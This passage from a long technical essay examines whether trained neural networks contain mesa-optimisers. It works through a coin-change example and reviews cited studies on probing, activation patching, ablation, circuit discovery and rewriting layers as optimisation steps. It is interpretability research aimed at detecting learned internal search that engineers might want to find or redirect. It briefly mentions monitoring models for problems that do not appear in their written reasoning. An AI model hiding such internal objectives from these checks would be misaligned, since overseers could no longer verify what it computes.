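For networks without loops, a related result may favour Vendrov. Musat cites a 2025 proof by Jacot about ResNets, networks in which each layer adds its output to a running total. The smallest weight norm a ResNet needs to represent a function tracks the number of logic gates needed to approximate that function. A short program can repeat one line 100 times, but an arrangement of gates needs 100 copies of that line. Weight decay would therefore penalise a layered network for every repetition. Hubinger and colleagues had speculated that the smallest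 arrangement of gates that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimiser. If they were right, weight decay would push layered networks away from search, while pushing looped networks towards short programs, some of which search.

That conclusion depends on an unproved conjecture and on training getting close to the smallest possible norm. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) also notes that small networks can directly encode small arrangements of gates. It leaves open whether the bias extends to all short programs and what that would mean for practical training.

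### Depth and repeated steps

*Searching for Search* points out that each layer of a transformer runs only once per forward pass, which puts a hard limit on the number of serial steps. A search that scores candidates at several stages also needs a separately learned copy of its scoring routine for each stage. These copies make the search longer to describe, which weakens the compression argument even if training does favour short descriptions.

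A recurrent network avoids both problems by passing its results through the same weights many times. Language models can also partly get around the limit. Each word they write starts a new forward pass that can draw on the earlier text, so they can spread a long computation over many words.

In the coin puzzle, dynamic programming needs 100 serial steps to reach a total of 100. A 50-layer transformer that did one step per layer would get only halfway in one forward pass. A recurrent network could repeat one learned step 100 times.

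But some problems have parallel shortcuts. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) describes one for finding routes on a map. If a network starts with the routes that use one road, it can join pairs of them into routes of two roads, then join pairs of those into routes of four. After L rounds it can cover routes of 2<sup>L</sup> roads.

The same method works for coins. It starts with the payments that use a single coin, and in each round it finds the best way to make every total by combining two payments from the round before. Seven rounds cover payments of up to 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 coins, which is enough for the longest possible payment, 100 coins of value 1. This requires much more parallel work. Each round considers about 2,600 ways of splitting the totals in two, or about 18,000 over all seven rounds, whereas the slow method considers at most 300 candidates for a set of three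 coins. A 50-layer network is deep enough for the faster method if its layers are wide enough. The depth limit therefore excludes some search algorithms, but not search in general.

### Predictions about knapsack, mazes and chess

*Clarifying mesa optimization* (2023) predicted that networks trained on knapsack problems, mazes and chess would use heuristics that contained fragments of optimisation. As supporting evidence it cited AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that normally combines a network with a tree search. Without the tree search, the program still played very well, with a rating of 3,055. The essay acknowledged that the network might be simulating moves internally, so the rating doesn't show whether it relied on heuristics or on a search of its own.

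Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues (2025), in *KNARsack*, came close to directly testing the knapsack prediction. They trained a network on problems with up to 16 items and a weight limit of up to 16, giving it only the correct selections to learn from. It found the exact solution to 38.5% of new problems of the largest size it had trained on. A pair of networks that also learned from the intermediate steps of dynamic programming solved about 90%. The first network solved no problems with 32 items and a weight limit of 32, while the best pair solved 51%.

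The network trained on answers alone ran for two rounds per item, and the dynamic-programming table has one row per item, so the network probably didn't fail for lack of serial steps. Požgaj and colleagues did not examine how it worked, but a network that had found the dynamic program should have done much better than 38.5%. They also noticed that the network that reads the solution from a finished table generalised worse when it could see the items' values, which it didn't need. Apparently it took the shortcut of guessing the solution from the values instead of learning to follow the table.

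We have more evidence about how networks find shortest paths, a problem close to maze-solving. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in networks of up to 10 points. The models were 99.42% accurate, but the analysis found no evidence of dynamic programming. A model's first layer represented each connection as a position in an abstract space, where connections near each other in the network tended to be close together. The second layer attended to the connections at the current point and those at the destination, and the model appeared to choose the next point by finding the smallest distance between the two sets.

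This is roughly what the 2023 essay predicted, since the model compares nearby options without exploring whole paths. Cohen and colleagues wrote the method as a separate program, which was 99.32% accurate. The similar scores don't prove that the model uses the same method, but its mistakes fit the explanation. The mistakes were concentrated in cases with many paths only slightly longer than the shortest, where approximate distances would be least reliable.

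Transformers trained on artificial grammars provide evidence on the other side. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) used grammars that build long sequences from nested phrases. Dynamic programming can work out the structure of such a sequence by recording which stretches form a phrase, then joining neighbouring phrases into larger ones. The trained models' activations contained these records, and their attention connected the positions that the procedure has to combine. The researchers concluded that the models "largely mimic dynamic programming", though they considered it nearly impossible to identify the exact version. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) later constructed a transformer that builds these records layer by layer, which confirms that the architecture can implement the procedure.

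The grammar result is evidence that gradient descent can train a transformer to do dynamic programming. It is less relevant to whether gradient descent finds optimisers, because working out which phrases are possible doesn't require ranking them by an objective.

Looped networks do well on many textbook algorithms even without seeing the intermediate steps. Mohsenvand trained a single looped block on 30 algorithms using only the final answers, and it averaged 97.2% on a standard test with inputs larger than those in training. One of the largest remaining errors was in building optimal search trees, which arrange items so that looking them up takes as little time as possible. Gradient descent did not find the usual method, a dynamic program that compares many possible trees. The block also has comparison built in, since it scores the possible intermediate points between two items and, in half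 of its channels, keeps the best. Its successes are therefore better evidence of what training can do with a built-in search step than of whether training would invent one.

### The effects of data and starting weights

The same network may learn different methods from different amounts of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as an attempt to minimise the total length of two descriptions, one of the learned rule and one of whatever the rule fails to predict. For N training examples, the part of the total that depends on the choice of rule is:

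length of the rule + N × extra bits per example

Suppose a heuristic takes 50 bits to describe and its mistakes add 0.1 bits per example, while an exact procedure takes 250 bits and makes no mistakes. The exact procedure takes fewer bits in total only when there are more than 2,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The digits' colours were a simple but unreliable clue. Watermarks in the images carried extra information, but a network could use it only by memorising many patterns. As the data increased, the networks moved from simpler clues to more complex and predictive ones, in line with the theory. More data can therefore lead a network to replace a crude heuristic with a better rule, but it can also make memorisation worthwhile. The theory doesn't account for how much computation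 a rule takes to run, so it doesn't answer Vendrov's objection.

Chance also affects which method a network learns. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026), Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers, a task that one attention layer can do. When they removed the second attention layer from each trained network, some networks still sorted perfectly and others failed almost completely, although they differed only in their random starting weights. In one set of 100 networks, 26% relied on both layers. Increasing the scale of only the second layer's starting weights from 0.010 to 0.013 raised this to 100%, and increasing only the first layer's to 0.012 reduced it to zero.

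Both kinds of network seem to narrow down a set of candidates for the next number. In the two-layer kind, the first layer appears to give the second an upper limit, so the second works with a smaller range. Unlike the simpler networks, the two-layer networks could sort much longer lists than they had trained on. But the simpler networks generalised better when the task was to find the smallest number in a list.

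Gatmiry and colleagues also trained networks on the greedy coin rule, with a different set of coins in each problem. The networks varied more in how much they used the second layer, and those that used it more tended to perform better on larger sets of coins. All the networks had the same task and computation budget, so neither the compression argument nor Vendrov's reply can explain why only some of them learned to use the second layer.

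## How to test what kind of computation a circuit performs

Gatmiry and colleagues distinguished their two kinds of sorting network by removing a layer and by testing the networks on longer lists. Researchers have several other ways to find out what a circuit computes. All of them can mislead, and the coin puzzle makes most of the mistakes easy to see.

### Probing for candidates and plans

A search has to represent its candidates somewhere, so researchers can look for them with probes. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations in one layer and train a small model to predict some fact about each input from those activations. In a network that pays sums with coins of 1, 3 and 4, that fact might be the number of coins in a payment that a search would consider but usually reject, such as one 3 with the rest in 1s. For a total of 6, that payment takes four coins. An optimiser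 needs this number to compare the payment with 3+3, but the greedy rule, the division procedure and the stored table don't.

The probe would probably succeed on all four circuits anyway. Paying with one 3 and the rest in 1s always takes two coins fewer than the total, which every circuit has to represent, so the probe only has to learn to subtract 2. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal effect on the network's output, and that a powerful enough probe can extract anything that can be worked out from those activations. Researchers often use linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum, but that restriction doesn't help when the calculation is this easy. A better check is to train the same probe on the total alone. If it does equally well, its success on the network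 is no evidence of a search.

A probe may also detect a different feature from the one its designers intended. *Searching for Search* discusses probes that predicted "king safety" from the activations of AlphaZero, a game-playing program. King safety is correlated with the number of pieces on the board, so the probes might have been detecting that number instead. Sharkey and colleagues think researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, then test them by intervening on the network.

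A failed probe is just as ambiguous. Suppose a network marks 3+3 as its leading candidate by turning two neurons both on or both off. No weighted sum of the two activations separates matching states from differing ones, so a linear probe would miss this signal even if the network relied on it. The failure rules out only the possibility that the network represents its candidates in a format the probe can read.

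A network may well store its candidates in a format that is hard to recognise. Expert chess players remember a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, and they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. A network might compress its candidates in a similar way, and *Searching for Search* argues that the more a network compresses a representation, the harder it is to distinguish from noise.

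### Activation patching and ablation

Activation patching tests whether a network uses a piece of information by overwriting it with a value from another run. Suppose a network pays 6 with 3+3, and researchers change its count of the coins in 3+3 from 2 to 5. An optimiser should switch to the second-best payment, 4+1+1. The other circuits, the division procedure and the table, contain no such count. If researchers change the division procedure's remainder from 2 to 1, it returns 4+1, which pays only 5. The table also returns 4+1 if they give it the key for 5. A switch to the second-best payment of the correct total would therefore be evidence of an optimiser.

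If a patch made the circuit return a different payment of the correct total, this would not be conclusive evidence that the circuit compares candidates, because a circuit that follows the greedy rule can produce a similar result without comparing anything. If researchers force its first coin to be a 3 instead of a 4, it pays the remaining 3 with another 3 and returns 3+3. To exclude this explanation, researchers have to show that they changed a candidate's score and not the choice itself.

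Patching can also miss components that do the same thing in both runs. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of swapping activations between a prompt about the capital of France and one about the capital of Italy. The swap can reveal which components make the answer "Paris" rather than "Rome", but not which components make it a city, because the answer is a city in both runs. Similarly, an optimiser that always looks for the fewest coins has the same objective in every run, so swapping activations between runs would not reveal where the objective is.

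Another difficulty is that features depend on one another. *Searching for Search* doubts that researchers could make a chess network treat the king as safe without disturbing many related features, or make a network compute 2 + 2 = 5 without ruining its arithmetic.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, and the pattern of damage can distinguish between kinds of circuit. Without the adder that counts coins, the optimiser would still produce valid payments but would choose badly among them for most totals. Deleting one entry from the table ruins the payment for only one total. Removing the greedy rule's ability to use 4s improves its payment for 6, because it then pays 3+3, which uses fewer coins. Real networks also have components that reduce performance on a task. Sharkey and colleagues warn that the usual methods for finding circuits work poorly on these components and on backups,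 which take over when researchers remove something else. A component with a backup can therefore look useless even if the network normally relies on it.

Ablation can also mislead when it harms a network, because the harm may come only from giving later layers values that never occurred in training. Researchers often replace a component's activation with its average instead of zero, but a neuron that switches between 0 and 1 never produces its average during training.

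How researchers measure the damage also matters. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can match a network's average performance on a task but predict its individual answers poorly. The greedy rule and the optimiser agree on about three-quarters of all totals, so an average could easily hide the cases where they differ.

### Extra computing time

A search with more time can consider more candidates, so its answers may improve. Suppose the coin optimiser has to pay 6, considers one payment per step, starting with 4+1+1, and returns the best one so far. It returns 4+1+1 after one step and 3+3 after two or more. The greedy rule always returns 4+1+1 and the table always returns 3+3, regardless of how much time they have.

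This test suits recurrent networks, which can repeat their steps. The nearest equivalent for a transformer is to have it generate more words before it answers, but the extra words may change how it computes the answer, as well as how long it computes.

If a circuit's answer improves when it has more time, that is only weak evidence of search, because any slow procedure needs time to finish. A circuit that divides 100 by 4 through repeated subtraction needs 25 steps, and it has only part of the answer until then. The evidence is stronger if the circuit produces a complete answer and later replaces it with a better one, but a heuristic can do that too. For example, to make 6 from the fewest coins worth 1, 3 and 4, a greedy rule would first choose 4+1+1, and a second rule could then replace that with 3+3. A circuit that doesn't improve with extra time may still use search, because the search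 may finish within the normal time.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can also change the problem so that different methods give different answers. Suppose the coins change to 1, 4 and 5. The optimiser and the greedy rule can both take the new coin values as input, but the division procedure and the table are still built for the old coins. The last column below uses the old coins with a total much larger than 100, the highest total the table covers.

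| Circuit | 6 with coins 1, 4, 5 | 8 with coins 1, 4, 5 | 400 with coins 1, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 5+1 | 4+4 | One hundred 4s |
| Greedy rule | 5+1 | 5+1+1+1, two coins too many | One hundred 4s |
| Division procedure | 3+3, no longer possible | 4+4 | One hundred 4s |
| Stored table | 3+3, no longer possible | 4+4 | No entry |

One test input is not enough. The greedy rule does as well as the search on 6, and the table does as well as the search on 8, so it takes both inputs to distinguish the search from the other two. Distinguishing the table from the division procedure takes a third input.

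A better heuristic could still pass all three tests by paying in 4s if the total is a multiple of 4 and otherwise taking the largest coin that fits. With the new coins, it fails at 13, returning 5+5+1+1+1 instead of 5+4+4. A sufficiently elaborate collection of rules could therefore succeed on any finite set of inputs, although each new success makes the required collection longer and less plausible.

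Failure is ambiguous too. A network could search over payments but have learned to generate only those made from coins of 1, 3 and 4. It would look like a lookup table because it would fail with the new coins, but only because its search never included 5+1.

### A changed objective

The most direct test of an optimiser is to change its objective and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Suppose each 4 now counts as three coins. An optimiser with this scoring pays 8 with 3+3+1+1, because that counts as four coins and 4+4 counts as six. The greedy rule and the table still return 4+4.

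The new objective must be one that the old rule doesn't already satisfy. If each 3 counted double instead, the unchanged greedy rule would always give the best payment. Researchers also need an objective that the network hasn't trained on. A network trained to use either the fewest or the most coins might switch between the greedy rule and paying everything in 1s, which would look like a search with a changeable goal.

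A negative result may mean only that researchers changed the wrong thing. In search programs that people write, the target has a known form, such as a function that evaluates positions in some chess programs or a destination in the route-finding algorithm A*. *Searching for Search* points out that nobody knows what form a target would take in a search that a network had learned. The objective might also be built into every step, which would make the circuit an optimiser that engineers could not easily redirect.

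Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, proposes identifying a network's algorithm by retraining it with gradient descent and measuring how quickly it learns related tasks. The formulas 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) always give the same answer, so testing a network's outputs can't show which one it uses. But a network that uses the first needs one adjustment to compute 4x + 2 and two to compute 4(x + 1). The reverse is true for a network that uses the second. A network that had memorised four answers would have to change all four for either task.

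Morrison trained two small networks, with the same design but different starting weights, to compute 2x + 2. One then learned 4x + 4 and similar tasks faster, and the other learned 4x + 2 and similar tasks faster. He concluded that the first network did not use the algorithm 2x + 2 but might use 2(x + 1), and the reverse for the second. Two networks are not much evidence. This definition also makes a network's algorithm depend partly on how researchers train it afterwards, which Morrison accepts. But the idea suits the coin puzzle well, because a new objective requires one change to the optimiser's scoring but many changes to a table.

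### Reading the algorithm from the weights

Researchers can try to avoid these ambiguities by working out the algorithm from the weights. In the coin network, a table would appear as components that each respond to one total and produce the payment for it. The greedy rule would appear as a series of checks on which coins fit. A search would have components that build several payments, others that count the coins in each, and others that compare the counts to determine the output.

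The likely mistake is to see a familiar algorithm that isn't there. Researchers often interpret a component from the inputs that activate it most strongly, and those inputs depend on which dataset they search. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of the language model BERT in which people interpreted the same pattern of activations very differently depending on which dataset the examples came from. They also complain that researchers commonly treat hypotheses as conclusions.

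A good explanation of a circuit should let researchers predict what happens when they change a component, including unusual failures. It should also be precise enough for them to build a replacement part by hand, as Nick Cammarata and colleagues did for a curve detector in 2020. Researchers can check their methods on networks whose algorithms they already know, using software that turns simple programs into network weights. Before testing the coin network, they could build all four circuits this way and find out which tests distinguish them.

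### Agent and device descriptions

Statistics offers a way to compare explanations without opening the network. A "device" description specifies which output follows from each input. An "agent" description specifies a goal and predicts the output that best serves it. A researcher starts with some odds between the two and updates them with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the behaviour if agent ÷ probability of the behaviour if device)

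Suppose the device description says that the network follows the greedy rule, and the agent description says that it pays with the fewest coins. Each description assigns a 99% probability to the answer it predicts and 1% to the other's answer. If the network pays 6 with 3+3, the odds in favour of the agent description rise by a factor of 99. Two more such answers, at 10 and 14, bring the total factor to about 970,000.

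The method has trouble distinguishing an agent from a device that is a table of the best payments, because the two descriptions always predict the same answers, so observations never change the starting odds. Statisticians usually set those odds to favour short descriptions. For a table with 10,000 entries, that would strongly favour the agent, even if the network contained the table. Like Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, the comparison is useful for predicting behaviour but cannot show that a circuit searches.

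### Several explanations for one network

Even tests of a network's internals may fail to single out one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neurons' activations, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit.

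Starting from candidate algorithms did not show which one the network used. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A and not B, or B and not A". For each formula, the researchers looked for neurons that could correspond to its intermediate steps, then tested by intervention whether changing the neurons had the same effect as changing the steps. Both formulas passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

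The two formulas also resemble different kinds of computation. The first calculates the answer from two simpler facts, while the second lists the two pairs of inputs that give 1, as a table would. A perfect score on a strict causal test therefore did not show whether this network was closer to memory or to direct computation.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Preferring the simplest interpretation did not narrow the choice to one.

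XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so explanations of a network that computes it have few chances to fail. A network with a richer task might have fewer valid explanations, but Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They did not count the algorithms that those circuits might implement.

Some researchers don't think an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over whether interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so produce misleading explanations. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still help to predict and control the network. That may be enough for engineers who want to redirect a search, because they can test the change directly, but it isn't enough to classify a circuit if one valid explanation describes a search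 and another describes a lookup table.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the more modest question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever that algorithm is. Their method makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the task, then measures how closely the activations of different networks match, allowing for linear transformations. Two networks get a high score if they match each other at least as closely as they match their own variants.

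Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that checked whether a list contained every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for this task, four that sorted the list and two that relied on counting, and made 100 networks from each. Pairs of networks made from the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 between networks from different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

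They also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The average score was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families, though a few cross-family pairs scored unexpectedly high.

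In principle, researchers could use this method to compare a trained network with a handmade optimiser, heuristic and lookup table for the same task. The sorting results suggest that they could identify the broad kind of algorithm without an exact match. But a trained network might use an algorithm that nobody thought to build, and researchers must first find out which components matter to the task.

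### The cost of finding circuits

Finding those components can take a huge amount of computation. A network of only 50 neurons has about 10<sup>15</sup> possible subsets, far too many to check one by one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many of the searches researchers would like to do are NP-hard, which means that no method is likely to be fast in every case. These include finding a small circuit that reproduces a behaviour, and finding a small set of neurons whose removal or patching changes it. The searches are no easier in shallow networks in general, and no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest.

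The difficulty also depends on how many inputs the circuit has to cover. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on particular inputs is equivalent to a well-studied logic problem, for which good software exists. Matching it on all possible inputs is a harder kind of problem. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits often look right on researchers' examples and fail elsewhere. Such failures make circuits harder to classify, because an optimiser and a good heuristic may differ only on unusual inputs.

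Some weaker goals are achievable. Adolfi and colleagues give a fast method for finding a circuit that reproduces the network's answer on a given input and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks the circuit, though it may also contain many useless neurons. Popular methods that remove one component at a time, keeping only those whose removal makes a difference, probably find circuits of this kind. Researchers can also check fairly quickly whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination of neurons from a small set, which would help to detect backups.

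These results concern the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

### Whether anyone could classify every circuit

No one is close to classifying every circuit in a large model, and two leading research teams have turned to other goals. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering by December 2025, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months,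 including monitoring models for problems that don't appear in their written reasoning and investigating why models misbehave. These changes make a full account less likely to appear soon, though they don't prove that one is impossible.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field believed. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that about 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes neurons as units whose behaviour researchers can summarise briefly and predict.

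*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives some support to this view. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so even recalling a single fact can involve a large circuit.

Testing what a circuit computes is harder in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per word or word fragment to keep its predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

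Knowing what each neuron responds to would not be enough to classify the circuits. A neuron that responds to the payment 3+3 could be part of a circuit that searches through candidate payments or one that looks the payment up in a table. To find out which, researchers would have to run the tests on the circuit around it, and neurons can combine into far more circuits than there are neurons.

Confirming that every circuit is an optimiser or part of one would also require a complete list of circuits, and it is unclear what that list would contain. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began by treating circuits as units that training selects, but concluded that the real problem was deciding where one circuit ends and another begins. A random sample could show roughly how common optimisers are with much less work, but researchers would still have to agree on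 what they were sampling from.

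## Layers that can be written as optimisation steps

Researchers can make almost any network look like an optimiser, without testing it, by rewriting the arithmetic in its layers as the solution to a minimisation problem. Most of these rewritings are correct regardless of what the network has learned. Researchers have separately studied whether training teaches some networks to fit a model to the examples in their input. The answer depends on the network, and the evidence of optimisation is good for a few small ones.

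### Functions as minimisations

For any function f, the output f(x) is the value of y that minimises:

‖y − f(x)‖²

This objective is the squared distance between y and f(x), so it is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. By this standard, the stored table in the coin puzzle is an optimiser, because it minimises the distance between its output and the table entry. The objective is useless for prediction, like the one a brick maximises, because nobody can write it down without already knowing the answer.

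Other rewritings are less empty. ReLU, a function that many networks apply to each neuron, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. It therefore returns the non-negative number nearest to its input, which is 3 for an input of 3 and 0 for an input of −2. Softmax, which turns a list of scores s<sub>i</sub> into probabilities p<sub>i</sub>, returns the probabilities that maximise:

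Σ p<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub> − Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>

The first term is the average score, which is highest when all the probability goes to the best option. The second is the entropy, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly. With scores of 1 and 0, the two terms add up to 1.00 if the first option gets all the probability and 1.19 if the split is even. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, which bring the total to 1.31, the maximum.

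This objective shows that softmax strikes a compromise between picking the best option and spreading the probability. But a network computes the probabilities directly, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, rather than by trying out different probabilities. If solving a minimisation problem were enough to make a component an optimiser, every neuron with a ReLU would be one, including the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

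### Attention as a step in a Hopfield network

Attention can also be written as an optimisation step. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each word. For each word, it measures how similar the query is to the keys of that word and the words before it, turns the similarities into weights with softmax, and returns the weighted average of the corresponding values.

A Hopfield network is a kind of memory that recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy. Every state of the network has an energy, which is low near the stored patterns, and the network retrieves a pattern by moving downhill. In one modern version, the energy of a state q is:

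½‖q‖² − (1/β) log Σ exp(β k<sub>i</sub>·q)

Here the k<sub>i</sub> are the stored patterns and β controls how sharply the network distinguishes between them. At each step the network replaces q with an average of the patterns, weighted by a softmax of their similarities to q. This update never increases the energy, and it is the same calculation as attention in which each pattern serves as both key and value.

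Suppose the stored patterns are the numbers 1 and −1, β is 2 and the current state is 0.5. The memory lookup weights the patterns by about 0.88 and 0.12, which gives a new state of 0.76. This update is also an optimisation step, because it lowers the energy from −0.44 to −0.49. More steps would bring the state to about 0.96, close to the stored 1.

The equivalence is looser in an actual transformer. Keys and values come from different weights, and the layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing the input. Each layer also has its own keys, and therefore a different energy, so nothing guarantees that a word's activations keep reducing any one quantity as they pass through the network.

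### Nested Learning

Nested Learning, the framework that came nearest to the universal claim, extends this kind of description to whole models. Behrouz and colleagues start by rewriting gradient descent itself. A step from the current weights W<sub>t</sub> chooses the weights W that minimise:

(gradient at W<sub>t</sub>)·W + (1/2η)‖W − W<sub>t</sub>‖²

The first term rewards moving downhill, the second penalises moving far, and the learning rate η sets the balance between them. Each nested problem has its own data and parameters, and steps of this kind update the parameters.

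Their main example is linear attention, a simpler form of attention without the softmax. It keeps a matrix M and updates it for every new word by adding the product of the word's value and key:

M<sub>t</sub> = M<sub>t−1</sub> + v<sub>t</sub>k<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>

The layer's output is M<sub>t</sub> multiplied by the query. The update to M is one step of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 1, on the objective −(Mk<sub>t</sub>)·v<sub>t</sub>, which is low when M turns the key into a vector that points the same way as the value. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, note that this is the energy function of a classical Hopfield network. On its own, this objective has no best M for the layer to approach, because a larger M can always lower it further. The layer takes one step for each word, each time on a new objective.

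Behrouz and colleagues also compare linear attention with an MLP layer, simplified to a single matrix. Both multiply their input by a matrix, but only linear attention's matrix, M, changes as the model processes a prompt. This comparison helps show which parts of a model can adapt to a prompt. Engineers can also derive new layers by changing the objective. Using the squared error ½‖v<sub>t</sub> − Mk<sub>t</sub>‖² instead gives DeltaNet, a layer that corrects what it has stored under a key instead of only adding to it. Behrouz and colleagues used the framework to design Hope, a model with memory blocks that update at several speeds.

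The framework is much less useful for finding out what the circuits in a trained network do. Linear attention has the same update rule with random weights as it does after training, so it counts as an optimisation process in both cases.

### Why these descriptions cannot classify circuits

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a description of this kind can fit. It proves that a transformer block gives the same output if part of the prompt is removed and the MLP's weights are changed to compensate. In a simplified example, suppose the attention layer outputs 3 with the full prompt and 2 with part of it removed, and the MLP multiplies by 5. With the full prompt, the block outputs 15. With the shorter prompt, it would still output 15 if the MLP multiplied by 7.5, so the removed part has the same effect as raising the weight by 2.5.

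As the model reads more words, the equivalent weight keeps changing, and Dherin and colleagues wrote each change as a step of gradient descent. They were careful about what this means. The model never computes the changed weights, and any sequence of additions can take this form. If a weight changes by G, a step of gradient descent with learning rate h produces the same change on the objective:

−GW ÷ h

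Suppose a weight goes from 5 to 7 and then to 4. With a learning rate of 1, these changes are gradient descent steps on −2W and then on 3W. Each objective is derived from the change it is supposed to explain, so it could not have been used to predict that change. The result also holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones. For Dherin and colleagues, the useful content is that each step measures how much one more word changes the output of attention.

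Attention has been described as an optimisation step in several other ways. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) shows that the output of softmax attention equals the prediction of a second, imaginary model after one step of gradient descent. For prompts that contain earlier answers and their scores, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, related attention to policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

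These interpretations can all be true at once because they are different ways to write similar arithmetic. For the same reason, none of them identifies an objective that engineers could look for in the layer. Like the interpretation in *YuriiFormer*, they cannot be used to distinguish a planning circuit from a curve detector.

### Fitting a line in one forward pass

Language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. One explanation is that training has given the model a procedure for fitting a small model to the examples. Unlike the rewriting of layers as optimisation steps, this explanation could be false for a given network.

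Suppose that the prompt contains pairs of numbers x<sub>i</sub> and y<sub>i</sub>, followed by a new number x<sub>q</sub>, and the network has to predict the matching y. A simple way to do this is to find a weight w such that w times x<sub>i</sub> is close to y<sub>i</sub>. The squared error on the examples is:

½ Σ (y<sub>i</sub> − wx<sub>i</sub>)²

A step of gradient descent multiplies each example's error by its input, adds up the results and changes w in proportion:

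new w = w + η Σ (y<sub>i</sub> − wx<sub>i</sub>)x<sub>i</sub>

If w starts at zero, the term wx<sub>i</sub> disappears and the first step gives w = η Σ y<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>. Multiplying this by x<sub>q</sub> gives the prediction:

η Σ y<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>q</sub>)

Linear attention computes exactly this if its keys are the inputs x<sub>i</sub>, its values are the answers y<sub>i</sub>, its query is x<sub>q</sub> and its weights supply the factor η. The derivation also works for lists of numbers, with the dot meaning the dot product. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, includes the result as a lemma.

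Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1. Each answer is twice its input, so the best prediction is 6.

| Method | Weight w | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1 | 3 |
| Two gradient steps | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Three gradient steps | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| Least squares, the best possible fit | 2 | 6 |

The one-step prediction is also a similarity-weighted lookup, where similarity is the product of a stored input and the query. The stored answers are 2 and 4. The first gets a weight of 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 0.3, and the second gets a larger weight of 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6 because its input is more similar to the query. The weighted sum is 0.6 + 2.4 = 3. This calculation doesn't compare predictions with answers, because when w is zero every prediction is zero and the errors that gradient descent needs are just the answers. There is therefore no more reason to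 call a network that takes exactly one step from zero an optimiser than to call it a memory.

Unlike the first step, the second needs the errors that remain after the first. The network has to use its current w to calculate these errors, which are 2 − 1 = 1 and 4 − 2 = 2. Researchers could test for this with activation patching. If they changed w from 1 to 3 after the first step, the second step would bring it back to 2.5, closer to the best value of 2. Flint's definition of an optimising system requires this kind of recovery.

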